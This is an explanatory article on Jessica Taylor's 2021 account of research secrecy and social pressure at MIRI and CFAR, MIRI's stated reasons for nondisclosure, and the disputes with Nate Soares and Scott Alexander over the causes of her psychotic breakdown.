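# Insider critiques of secrecy at MIRI and CFAR: Jessica Taylor's 2021 account and the replies

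## MIRI, CFAR and the reasons MIRI gave for keeping research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes its stated mission at the time as creating a friendly, self-improving AI. By the mid-2010s, its staff were doing mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an advanced AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. They expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, and they thought catastrophe was likely if the builders did not understand what they had made.

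Jessica Taylor joined MIRI as a researcher in 2015, choosing it over a better-paid offer from Google, and left in June 2017. On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. In 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage Research, another group with links to the same social circle. This prompted Taylor to write *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), posted on the forum LessWrong that October. Taylor wrote that secrecy and social pressure had silenced doubts around MIRI and had contributed to her own psychotic breakdown in the autumn of 2017. Staff and other readers, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, disputed parts of this. Taylor answered them in December with *Occupational Infohazards* (2021).

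### Two organisations in one community

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the second organisation in Taylor's title, taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in Berkeley in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* page. MIRI was involved from the start. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* notes that MIRI announced the group's name in one of its progress reports. In CFAR's late 2025 fundraising post, Salamon recalls taking on the work at the suggestion of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher.

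By 2018 Salamon was both CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board. CFAR had announced a new focus on AI safety in December 2016, while Taylor was at MIRI, and the two organisations ran a summer programme together for mathematicians and programmers who might do alignment research. In 2018 they added a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which mixed CFAR's material on reasoning with an introduction to MIRI's work. According to MIRI's review of 2018, there were eight of these workshops that year, one participant had joined MIRI's staff full-time, four had taken internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

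Salamon writes that between 2012 and 2020 a large majority of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Recruitment was never CFAR's only work. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), an open question session, CFAR's staff offered to explain why they did a lot of recruiting for alignment research and why they would not be happy doing only that. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the notice of a grant of $1,035,000 over two years, describes CFAR's workshops in general terms, as a way to help people avoid known biases and make better decisions.

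Both organisations were part of the rationalist community, a social and intellectual circle that had formed around LessWrong and was centred in Berkeley. Its members shared a familiarity with the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to think. Taylor writes that the people she wanted to work with at MIRI were arranging their "life decisions" around these essays, and that she met many of her friends through LessWrong and MIRI. About 1,900 people attended CFAR's longer programmes, and some of them later moved to the Bay Area. A MIRI researcher's employer, friends and intellectual tradition could therefore all belong to the same small community, which made it hard to keep a quarrel with the employer separate from the other two.

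Members of this community use the word *infohazard* for true information that is likely to cause harm if it spreads, such as a recipe for a pathogen. At MIRI the obvious candidate was any insight that would help somebody build AGI sooner, but Taylor reports that her colleagues also applied the word to some mathematics about agents that extort one another. In the second post, she complains that people around her had stretched it further, to cover facts about how members of the community had come to harm.

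### MIRI's case for secrecy

MIRI called its November 2018 policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they foresaw a particular benefit to safety. Nate Soares, the executive director, signed the announcement but noted that several colleagues had written parts of it. Bensinger (2018) linked to it on LessWrong the same day in *On MIRI's new research directions*.

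MIRI's case for privacy depends on what kind of research it was doing. Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused about the concept, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A student today can avoid the confusion because later mathematicians resolved it and passed on what they learned. Soares thought that notions such as "optimisation", and "aiming" an optimiser at a task, were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. Since 2017 MIRI had also been writing software in search of new foundations for optimisation. It wanted something as broadly applicable as gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks, but far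 easier to inspect and direct.

MIRI's first worry was that such a discovery would interest people who do not care about safety at all. Soares explained this with two examples.

One is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a small rounding error, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't report how far off a result may be. Interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound and returns guaranteed bounds on the answer. For example, the square root of any number between 4 and 9 must lie between 2 and 3. Working out the rules takes careful thought about error, but they make no calculation faster, so discovering them carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI runs. Soares wrote that if alignment insights turn out like this, MIRI ought to distribute them as widely as possible.

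The other example is probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how researchers arrived at machine learning, even though probability theory does not itself identify pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a network that does while hardly thinking about probability. If alignment insights are similar, publishing them could indirectly lead to more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

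Early on, a researcher cannot easily tell which sort of idea they are working on. A seventeenth-century mathematician studying games of chance could not have foreseen image classifiers. Soares concluded that MIRI should be conservative and slow about releasing research, with delays that might be very long. He also conceded that the argument is weaker if timelines (estimates of how soon AGI will arrive) are short. If existing deep learning is already close to AGI, new theory from MIRI would hardly have time to influence anyone's capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

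Soares's next reason was that worrying about dangerous ideas inhibits researchers' thinking. People who know that an idea might be dangerous, he wrote, hesitate to think it until they have considered the consequences, and because that is tiring, they mostly avoid the whole area. MIRI had tried "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a tedious process and the active support of all present. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely. Biosecurity has a similar problem, since discussing a defence in public can point a bad actor towards the weapon. The evidence from the closed rooms is weak, though, because Soares gives no count of sessions or results, and the people reporting the benefit, himself included, knew what the rooms were for.

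Soares added that early ideas were of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and most physicists lost nothing by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell to compress them into a few equations. MIRI's published theories were more like Faraday's notes than Maxwell's equations. Its best-known recent result was logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and machine learning researchers were not using it. Explaining this work took time, and readers of the papers often misunderstood the motive behind them. Working without an audience might also help researchers concentrate, as start-up founders say of working in stealth, though Soares did not consider this a major reason.

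Two of these reasons appear to conflict, since one treats the ideas as too useless to be worth sharing and the other treats them as too useful to share safely. Soares could consistently answer that the same ideas are useless now but might be potent in ten years. In that case, publishing early would cause harm only after other people had spent years developing the ideas, and some of those people might have developed them for alignment. How the two effects compare is an empirical question, and Soares gave his judgement but no estimate. He said he was trying to convey how he saw the decision, and did not claim to have an argument that would move any rational person to make the same one.

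One of his reasons is directly relevant to the later dispute. He wrote that even when a fear about an idea proved silly, MIRI gained by having researchers assess that fear before sharing the idea with the world, rather than before sharing it *internally*. This is an argument for keeping research within the institute while letting researchers talk freely there. It does not support compartmentalisation, which limits what members of an organisation may learn about each other's work.

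### The costs Soares admitted, and the predicted gain

Against all this Soares set five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, having fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose the help that prompt sharing would have given them.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other scientists.
- Funding would be harder to raise, because prospective donors could not see whether the work deserved support.
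- Keeping secrets has its own price, both in social strain and in logistics.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, partly through its joint workshops with CFAR, and he was not very worried about slowing other researchers down. He thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other drawbacks. That is a large concession, because outside feedback and sceptical donors are two of the usual ways a research group learns that it has gone wrong.

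Publication would not have made MIRI's work easy to judge. The policy therefore removed a weak outside check, though MIRI had few better ones. Soares said that, for the time being, the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. A guide for donors, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), likewise found the work so abstract, and so dependent on belief in MIRI's long-term vision, that its quality was "hard to independently judge".

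MIRI could afford to keep its research private because its funding had grown. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, with about 42 per cent of it in cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Soares said the policy had been too expensive in earlier years but had become workable because funding was less tight and interest in outreach had declined. In 2018 the total fell by 12 per cent and the number of donors by 16 per cent, but these declines are little evidence of how secrecy affected donations, because MIRI announced the policy only in late November and a cryptocurrency boom had inflated the 2017 figures.

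Soares predicted that keeping research private would bring "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". Outsiders had almost no way to test this. For several years MIRI had published forecasts of its progress in each research area, on a scale from 1 to 5, and had graded itself afterwards. In 2018 the grades for public work fell short of the forecast in three of the five areas and matched it in the other two. MIRI said that more of the research had stayed private than the forecaster, Scott Garrabrant, had expected, so the grades did not reflect its overall progress. It then stopped making the forecasts, saying it could not predict what it would disclose. Two years after the announcement, Soares reported that the research directions begun in 2017 had ["largely failed"].

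The policy was looser in practice than its name suggests. Within about a year of the announcement, Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to make an exception for his research agenda, which would be public by default. Soares replied in a comment that if everyone on a research programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. He wrote that the policy was there "to enable researchers" and that he did not want it to burden them with procedure. He did worry that people would be too quick to call their work obviously safe, because the machine learning field rewards publishing, and he wanted them to feel socially comfortable deciding not to publish. His explanation is in slight tension with the closed rooms, which were useful because everyone was confident that ideas would not get out easily, but it shows that he saw secrecy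 as a way to help researchers.

### What MIRI had announced while Taylor was there

All of this dates from at least about 17 months after Taylor left. It is good evidence of how MIRI's leaders reasoned about secrecy, but it can't be taken as a description of the rules she worked under.

The nearest public statement from Taylor's time at MIRI is *2017 Updates and Strategy*, which was out by 16 May 2017, when MIRI's newsletter mentioned it. It names Taylor as one of three researchers studying how certain idealised reasoning procedures could give rise to misaligned subagents. MIRI's senior staff had concluded that AGI might come sooner than they used to think. They planned to explore some new directions whose relevance to AI capabilities they could not yet judge, and to keep this work private "at least through late 2017". The update already gives two of the later reasons for privacy, which were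 to avoid hastening AGI and to spare researchers from weighing the dangers of each new result.

In spring 2017 MIRI kept one exploratory programme private, with a review due in the autumn, while other research went on in public. It also said then that the benefits of writing up results, and of the resulting papers, would often outweigh the time they took. By November 2018 secrecy was the default for most research, and Soares was arguing that exposition was a distraction. MIRI later described the change as gradual, a policy it had been "increasingly adopting" since early 2017, which places its start in Taylor's last months at MIRI. Neither the 2017 plan nor the 2018 announcement set out what researchers in the same office were allowed to tell one another. The main evidence on that is the testimony of people who were there, including Taylor's statement that managers told her and her colleagues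 not to ask what the others were working on.

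## Taylor's account of secrecy at MIRI, and the replies to it

Taylor traces the secrecy to early 2017, when people began to expect human-level AI sooner. At a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, another attendee remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around, and she gathered that a prominent researcher was persuading people to expect human-level AI within 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also shortened their estimates. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she writes that this sped up the social dynamics around her, and that MIRI "became very secretive about research".

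### What Taylor reports

Many of Taylor's colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She says that she and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone might then have to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. In *Occupational Infohazards*, she names the executive as Soares and describes a broader rule that researchers were not to talk to each other about research at all. The narrower version is safer to rely on, since she went back to it when Soares questioned her memory.

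Taylor also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People she doesn't name discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about timelines among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

The mathematics MIRI withheld concerned precommitment and extortion. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An extortionist can likewise bind itself to carry out a threat it would otherwise have no reason to carry out. Taylor says MIRI's leaders were considering models in which agents do this to each other, and kept the details secret because of harms they mostly did not specify. She links their caution to Yudkowsky's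 hostile reaction to "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment posted on LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Game theorists had been writing openly about commitment and threats since the Cold War, so any danger must have lain in the particular results, which outsiders can't assess.

Taylor reports all of this from her own time at MIRI, but some of her other claims are second-hand. She says MIRI pressed its members to sign a non-disclosure agreement during a legal dispute years before she arrived, though nobody pressed her to sign one. She had also heard, perhaps from Michael Vassar himself, that Soares was unhappy about Vassar distracting "his" employees. Vassar had once run MIRI and later became a critic of it. Soares did not recognise the story. He remembered asking a researcher whether they really wanted to spend so long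 talking to a different visitor, and he was confident that he had never stopped anyone from talking to anyone. Taylor added his correction to her post.

Soares did admit to something milder. When the people Taylor was talking to came up in conversation, he sometimes said he had little intellectual respect for them, usually adding that she need not share his view. He accepted that, because he was her employer, she might have heard this as discouragement. She was having difficulties at work and they were discussing whether she should leave, so even a hedged opinion from him could have influenced her strongly.

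### The conversation about building an AGI

The most disputed of Taylor's claims concerns what Soares told her about AGI. She writes that he said the pieces needed to make it were probably already available and someone just had to put them together. He would not say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out and told her she was capable of it. Taylor had a master's degree from Stanford, where she had studied machine learning, and she thought it was ridiculous to expect this of her. She came to believe that he was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge in order to be admitted to an inner ring.

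Soares had already replied to her first post in October 2021. He thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations. She had written, for example, that he said "we must" use an AI to design the nanotechnology for creating a human emulation. He remembered offering this, without much confidence, as his best concrete idea at the time, and by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He said such misunderstandings happened regularly in their conversations before she left.

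In December he described the AGI conversation in much the same way in a long comment under her second post. He recalled that Taylor argued AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and that he argued nobody could be confident of that without knowing what was missing. In exasperation he said that, for all they knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature, though he did not think this particularly likely.

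Soares thought the design task might have been an exercise he had been recommending for a couple of years. Every six months or so, a researcher opens a text file and tries to write pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for an aligned AI, ignoring limits on computing power. The attempt shows where the researcher is confused. Soares wrote that he had never believed Taylor could produce a workable AGI design, and had never meant to imply that he had one himself.

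Taylor defended her reading by appealing to implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without stating it. She argued that if Soares set the task to support his claim that the pieces were available, only a workable design would do, because AI researchers have produced plenty of unworkable ones and these don't support the claim. Her reasoning is sound if the task was meant to support the claim. On Soares's account it was not, and his account explains why a research manager would set such a task at all, whereas Taylor has to suppose that he wanted her to take part in a pretence.

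Taylor also softened her summary, which originally said MIRI claimed to know of a working AGI design. After a reader pointed out that the anecdote did not support this, she revised the summary to call it an implication of the exchange. She added Soares's denials to the anecdote itself.

The misunderstanding is still somewhat relevant to secrecy. A researcher who thinks her manager is withholding something dangerous can't easily ask what he meant, and Taylor wrote that asking more questions at the time had felt "expensive". If people in the office had explained their reasons freely, the confusion might have ended within an afternoon.

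### Was there a rule against asking?

Soares recalled that researchers had wanted the rule about colleagues' work. Several hoped to do closed research, and a long discussion followed about what they could keep private. Project leads could keep their results and directions private. Lists of participants were harder, because if one project's members named their collaborators, they might expose another project whose members preferred to say nothing. Soares recalled telling a group of researchers to stop circling these questions "like moths to a flame" and to come to him if they had trouble. When Taylor asked him more, he tried to tell her that she could work on whatever she liked, as openly as she liked, and that people on closed projects would approach her if they wanted her help.

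Taylor replied that she specifically remembered leadership announcing the policy at a meeting. She had thought it bad enough to complain about, and said MIRI might then have changed it. She added that Yudkowsky had not disputed in a recent conversation that it was the policy at some point.

Despite their different tones, Taylor's and Soares's accounts agree that MIRI let researchers conceal that they were working on something secret, and that Soares was the person to see about difficulties. They differ over whether MIRI forbade people to ask about such work. Soares did not mention a ban, but he thought it likely that somebody had said people shouldn't have to reveal whether they were doing closed research. A colleague could easily have heard that as an instruction not to ask. He also guessed that his misunderstanding with Taylor might date from shortly after MIRI "switched to non-disclosure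 by default", which would fit MIRI's later description of a gradual change.

### Taylor's inference from a bad rule to a hidden motive

In the discussion under her first post, Taylor argued that the rule could not have served its stated purpose. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rule conceals only whether a given person is working on a secret project.
2. Nobody could learn much about AI from that. A spy who tracked which researchers had started keeping secrets at the same time would do better to read more AI papers.
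3. MIRI could have let people say "I have a secret project" without naming it. This would have protected the research just as well and obstructed colleagues less.
4. When an organisation chooses a policy so clearly worse for its stated goal, it probably has another goal.

The other goal she suggested was to dominate people by isolating them from each other. She thought this could have happened without anyone planning it, through people copying one another.

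She called the rule "strictly dominated", meaning that the alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This is too strong, because if colleagues know that a specialist in some technique is doing secret work, they have a hint about its direction, and in a small institute they could probably guess the collaborators too. Refusing to answer also gives the secret away unless people with nothing to hide refuse as well, which is a reason to discourage the question itself. The rule therefore protected some information that her alternative would have exposed. That information was probably not worth much, and the weaker claim that the rule did more harm than good is quite plausible.

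The inference from a bad rule to a hidden motive is weaker still. Organisations adopt bad rules through haste and compromise. Soares described researchers arguing themselves to a standstill over privacy, which would produce a clumsy rule even if nobody wished to isolate anyone. Another participant in the discussion had the impression that many researchers liked the arrangement because it was simple; keeping quiet about everything takes less effort than tracking what one may say. Taylor answered that the policy was mandatory. That is a fair objection to calling it a personal preference, but a manager may well impose a simple rule on everyone because many of the staff prefer it.

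### The comparison with military secrecy

Other readers defended the rule as ordinary practice. Military and intelligence organisations give even trusted insiders only the information they need for their work, and people on some classified projects may not admit that the projects exist. Good practice in computer security similarly gives each user access only to the files and functions their job requires. Such limits need not imply distrust of anyone in particular, because the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know a secret. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of letting it slip, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with three people and about 33 per cent with twenty. One reader added that an organisation should set up its rules before it has anything to hide, because it may be too late by the time somebody recognises a dangerous result.

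This answers the charge that secrecy between colleagues is bizarre in itself, but it is less clear that the practice suited MIRI. A need-to-know system requires somebody who can tell who needs to know what, which is often possible on a weapons programme with a settled design. MIRI was still trying to work out which concepts it needed, so neither the researchers nor Soares could reliably predict whose half-formed idea would help whom. Having him introduce people with similar projects would have worked only as well as he understood every project. Taylor rejected the comparison on other grounds. She argued that mainstream organisations often work against their own missions, citing the official response to Covid, and that MIRI would have no reason to exist if mainstream policies were good enough.

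Secrecy also puts a strain on people, and readers disagreed about how well military institutions handle it. One guessed that they employ therapists staff can talk to about secret work. Others, including one who had done classified work, replied that employees who admit to a mental health problem can lose their security clearance, so they have good reason to hide it. The best example of such support that Taylor could think of at MIRI was that the leadership referred her to Salamon for psychological advice on keeping secrets. She did not take up the offer because she did not trust Salamon to put her interests first.

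If MIRI was planning to compete in building AGI, it would have had reason to fear spies and keep its work secret. Taylor recalls suggesting that MIRI try to persuade staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to care about alignment. She says Soares and Yudkowsky told her this was naive and that it was reasonable to develop precursors to AGI in-house and compete. Soares denied opposing such persuasion and did not remember talking about competition. He recalled saying that MIRI would have better luck solving alignment first and persuading people afterwards.

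The no-asking rule is hardest to reconcile with the closed rooms that Soares later praised for freeing researchers' thinking, because only the people in the room get that benefit. If each project is a separate room and nobody may ask about the others, a project's members may still talk freely among themselves, but outside researchers can't tell them that their idea is mistaken or their fear is silly.

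### A justification that outsiders could not check

Taylor's second argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because of its extraordinary claims about its own importance, but withheld the information they could have used to judge those claims. MIRI said this information was dangerous, she argued, but also withheld what they needed to judge whether it was. She compared the result to a black hole, which took in resources and information but never let out a sufficient justification for its own existence. In effect, she wrote, MIRI's leaders were asking people to "submit to their personal authority".

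This is too sweeping as a description of the policy's general rationale. MIRI published its reasons, and a donor could accept or reject them without seeing any secret results. Donors could not judge whether a particular result was dangerous, or whether the private research was any good. They had to trust MIRI on both points, although they could base their trust partly on its earlier published work, some of which was Taylor's.

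Taylor's argument is strongest on timelines. She says that MIRI became more secretive because of a belief that AGI was near, and that people then discouraged her from publishing her reasons for doubting it. If her account is right, the secrecy protected a belief used to justify it from criticism. Soares made this more awkward when he later defended the policy in 2018, because he conceded that one main argument for withholding theoretical results is weaker if AGI is near. Short timelines might still be a reason not to encourage a race, but open debate would have been the obvious way to find out whether they were correct.

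Taylor pointed out that people can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it, as mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries did when they used secret methods to win public contests. She complained that Soares and others had neither won bets nor produced persuasive arguments, and had relied on an impression of superior knowledge to dismiss people who disagreed. One reader objected that people who knew how to build AGI would want to hide that they knew. Taylor replied that in that case they should not expect anyone to believe them. Both points are reasonable, and together they imply that an institute in this position must either find reviewers whom outsiders trust or accept that outsiders will discount what it says.

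Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who received funding from MIRI but was not an employee, was more concerned by the internal secrecy policy than by anything else in Taylor's first post. Kosoy wrote that it might be right for only some employees to know certain secrets, but that it seemed extreme to send people through an executive because the mere existence of a project was too dangerous to mention. Kosoy wanted MIRI to be more open about its management and high-level plans, even if it kept technical results private, and thought its choices showed overconfidence that it could steer correctly "without the help of external critique". This openness would have addressed much of Taylor's complaint at little risk, since rules about who may ask what don't reveal how to build AGI. Kosoy had no inside knowledge and could not confirm that the policy existed. But Kosoy had not heard of it despite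 being funded by MIRI, which suggests that ordinary donors had not either.

### Results, and what Soares conceded

Taylor thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of a decent pace of research, and that this was a losing strategy by MIRI's own standards. MIRI needed alignment research to advance faster than AI capabilities. Secrecy helps only if it slows the people building AGI more than it slows the people trying to make AGI safe, and a small institute whose members can't discuss their work may well slow itself more.

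The private research went badly, as Soares admitted in 2020. In a statement about that year, which Taylor quotes, MIRI wrote that its research leaders were starting to look for more promising paths. The outcome counts against Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up the work, but it can't show that secrecy was to blame, because most ambitious research fails and these directions might have failed just as badly in public. Taylor also cited the statement as evidence that Soares had never had a workable AGI design. But a report of slow progress on alignment isn't evidence either way about such a design, and Soares denied having had one.

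Soares later came to agree with Taylor that a post on MIRI's blog had been misleading. The post, published while Taylor was at MIRI, said that MIRI was excited about OpenAI, then a new AI laboratory. When Taylor told Soares in 2017 that this was misleading, he insisted that it was not a lie, because "excited" could refer to the strength of a feeling without implying that the feeling was positive. In December 2021 he explained that he had felt some real hope about OpenAI but also a good deal of worry, and had thought it prudent to praise a new organisation in public while others tried to redirect it in private. He had assumed that readers would recognise an official statement as polite and not very informative.

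Soares now called this a mistake and credited Taylor with pointing it out early. He no longer thought he should speak for MIRI as an organisation, and intended to speak with full candour as himself, though he expected he might slip if a journalist cornered him. He made no similar concession about the secrecy rules. He publicly acknowledged her objection only after she had left MIRI and published her account, about four years after she first raised it.

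## The dispute over what caused the harm

Taylor dated her breakdown to October 2017, about four months after she left MIRI. She said psychedelics had played a part, but gave more weight to her work. For over a year, she said, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post on timelines could destroy the world. In *Occupational Infohazards* she added that her job had involved thinking about the worst things an AI might do, and that the main problem was having to think about them while mostly being unable to discuss them. While ill, she believed she was responsible for enormous harm, and she saw this belief as a natural extension of her thinking at work.

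The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. People who become psychotic often have delusions about what already preoccupied them, so an AI researcher might well fear catastrophe whatever had made her ill. Prolonged stress is a more plausible contributing cause, but her employer was not the only possible source of it.

### Alexander's explanation

Alexander argued in a comment under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that Taylor had left out the important context that she belonged to a group centred on Vassar. He wrote that these "Vassarites" believed ordinary society was corrupt, conformist and traumatising, and that people had to "jailbreak" themselves from it. This involved difficult conversations, breaking down the self and, at least sometimes, taking a lot of psychedelic drugs. By his account, Vassar thought MIRI and CFAR had wasted a chance to be better than the rest of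 society, and had tried to jailbreak many people connected with them. Alexander believed that the mixture of drugs and suspicion had pushed some of these people into psychosis or close to it. He said the group mostly saw the milder states as success and discouraged people from seeking treatment for the severe ones.

Taylor described several other cases of serious mental illness around MIRI and CFAR, but conceded that they were hard to attribute to the organisations because not everyone involved worked there. Alexander thought that most, and maybe all, of these people had been involved with either Vassar's circle or a breakaway group he regarded as its offshoot. On this view, the main connection with MIRI and CFAR was that Vassar's circle recruited from their social network.

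Alexander also defended MIRI's treatment of Taylor. She had complained that people around MIRI dismissed strange ideas about mental influence as crazy, whereas people at Leverage discussed them fairly openly. Alexander inferred that MIRI had told her to seek medical help, and he thought it had been right to do so and to be concerned. He acknowledged that he was biased as a psychiatrist.

He admitted he did not have "hard evidence of all these points", though he thought Taylor's text indirectly confirmed some of them. He did not believe Vassar meant any harm and saw no need to ostracise him, except perhaps from situations full of vulnerable people. But he had banned Vassar from meetups for readers of his blog, partly for these reasons.

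Alexander later added an update after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with his assessment. The two men agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network, and that some people there had been under Vassar's influence, though he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people then spread, which Vassar still denied. This was a considerable retreat from Alexander's original account, in which a leader had applied a method to his followers.

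### Taylor's omission, and the votes

Yudkowsky conditionally supported the criticism. He wrote that Alexander's account matched things he had heard earlier, although he could attest to very little of it from direct observation. If the account was true, he wrote, Taylor had deliberately omitted facts that would have made her story look very different, which he considered more manipulation than was acceptable in such a situation. He was hardly a neutral judge, but whether his objection is right depends on what Taylor left out.

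Taylor's first post did name Vassar, as someone she was collaborating with in 2017 and as a critic of people who led MIRI and CFAR. She told Yudkowsky that she hadn't thought Vassar's share of the responsibility was large enough to mention. When another reader called her an unreliable narrator, she pointed out that people who come to see a group as abusive almost always go through a stage of talking to someone who encourages them to look at its faults. That is a fair point, so her conversations with Vassar don't discredit her account of MIRI. But she would also have had similar conversations if he had misled her. She should have told readers how close the two were, because they needed to know that to judge what had caused her illness.

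By Taylor's account, her post had a score above +200 before Alexander commented. When she published her reply in December, the post stood at +61 and his comment at +382. A drop of about 140 points means that readers voted against the post or withdrew their support. Taylor inferred that they felt Alexander had discredited her. The timing makes this plausible, but the drop could also reflect other complaints in the thread. Several readers were angry that she had drawn attention away from Curzi's account of Leverage, and some found her comparisons misleading. At one point a reader noted that the post had 154 votes and a score of 59, which meant that many people had voted each way.

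It's also unclear how many of the people who voted for Alexander's comment knew about his update. He put it at the end, and one reader warned him that people who had already read the comment were likely to miss it. In any case, hardly any of the voters can have known firsthand what made Taylor ill.

LessWrong's staff also had doubts about the voting system. *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a notice in the discussion of Taylor's December post, introduced separate votes for a comment's overall merit and for agreement with it. The staff had asked Taylor first, and explained that threads like this one tended to go badly under the usual system.

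### Taylor's answer on causes

Taylor answered Alexander's claims one by one. She denied that Vassar had made her suspicious of MIRI. Before talking with him, she already sensed that people around her were acting in ways that harmed her or the organisation's mission, and she was relieved when he and others discussed this with her. She had also been taking psychedelics before she talked with him extensively. Of two other people who knew Vassar well, one said he had encouraged her to take fewer drugs. The other gave Alexander some support, saying Vassar had recommended some drugs to him and he had refused.

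In response to the charge that Vassar discouraged treatment, Taylor wrote that mutual friends first tried to look after her themselves and then, in communication with Vassar, arranged professional care. She later thought this was a reasonable decision. She also cited a text message that, she said, showed Vassar did not regard her illness as a success. She acknowledged that he thought mental states somewhat in the direction of psychosis could help with some kinds of intellectual work. The message and the decision about her care are the best evidence in her reply because they concern what Vassar did in her own case, while Alexander had only described Vassar's circle in general terms.

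She then turned to the other cases. Two people who had been ill and had talked with Vassar a good deal said publicly that he was not the main cause. Alexander told one of them that he disagreed. A third person thought a fixation on Vassar had helped bring on his episode, but he had spoken with Vassar very little and had picked up most of Vassar's ideas through others. That account is close to what Alexander still suspected after his update. Taylor also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had experienced psychosis without talking much to Vassar or to the leader of the breakaway group. If she was right, Alexander's "maybe all" was wrong, though "most" could still be true.

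Taylor attributed only a small minority of the influences on her illness to Vassar. Her "highly-uncertain guess" was that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more, though she thought structural factors mattered so much that assigning shares to individuals was partly nonsensical. The influences she listed included conversations at work, the writings of Carl Jung, and Alexander's novel *Unsong*, which contains a vivid description of hell. With so many influences, it is hard either to believe that one man caused her illness or to assign a large share of it to MIRI.

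Taylor made several corrections. She had accused Alexander of treating talk of "auras" and "demons" as a psychiatric emergency in itself. When he explained that he had meant such talk might be a symptom of psychosis, which was the emergency, she marked the rest of her paragraph as questionable. She also withdrew a detail about another person's death that she had filled in from her other impressions. In the comments she acknowledged a motive for protecting Vassar, who was her friend, and said it had probably made her write in a more "lawyer-y" way. She still did not think he was a primary cause. She deserves credit for disclosing the motive, but it is a reason to treat her low estimate of his share with some caution.

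Alexander and Taylor ended up close to agreement on how people should have responded to her. Alexander agreed that when someone first starts having strange thoughts, others should talk them over with that person and try to agree on how worrying they are, rather than demand treatment straight away. Taylor agreed that by the later stages it had made sense to treat her condition as an emergency.

### What a cluster of cases can show

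Even if most of the people who fell ill knew Vassar, his influence is only one possible explanation. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in a social circle know a certain man, and five of the 100 fall ill for reasons unrelated to him. On average, four of those five will know him. To show that Vassar made a difference, Alexander would have needed to compare rates of illness among similar people who did and did not spend time with him. Nobody in the discussion had those figures, and Alexander said that many people who worked with Vassar had not become psychotic.

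Vassar may also have attracted people who were already at risk. One of his friends said that Vassar sought out people with high "psychoticism", which in Hans Eysenck's theory is a personality trait and not an illness. Other readers replied that, if so, he should have been more careful with them. Another suggestion was that most people back away from someone close to a breakdown for fear of being blamed, so anyone who repeatedly tries to help becomes associated with the cases that go badly.

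Alexander offered a more modest version of his theory, in which Vassar was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggested they take drugs. This version doesn't require Vassar to have had unusual power over other minds, and it may be true of some cases. It fits Taylor's case less well if she was already taking psychedelics, although Vassar's encouragement could still have made matters worse.

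### Illness, workplace and secrecy

Participants often argued as if the cause of Taylor's illness would settle whether she was right about MIRI. But even if Vassar contributed a great deal, her job may have contributed too. One reader observed that a social environment could create the conditions for a breakdown that someone else then triggered.

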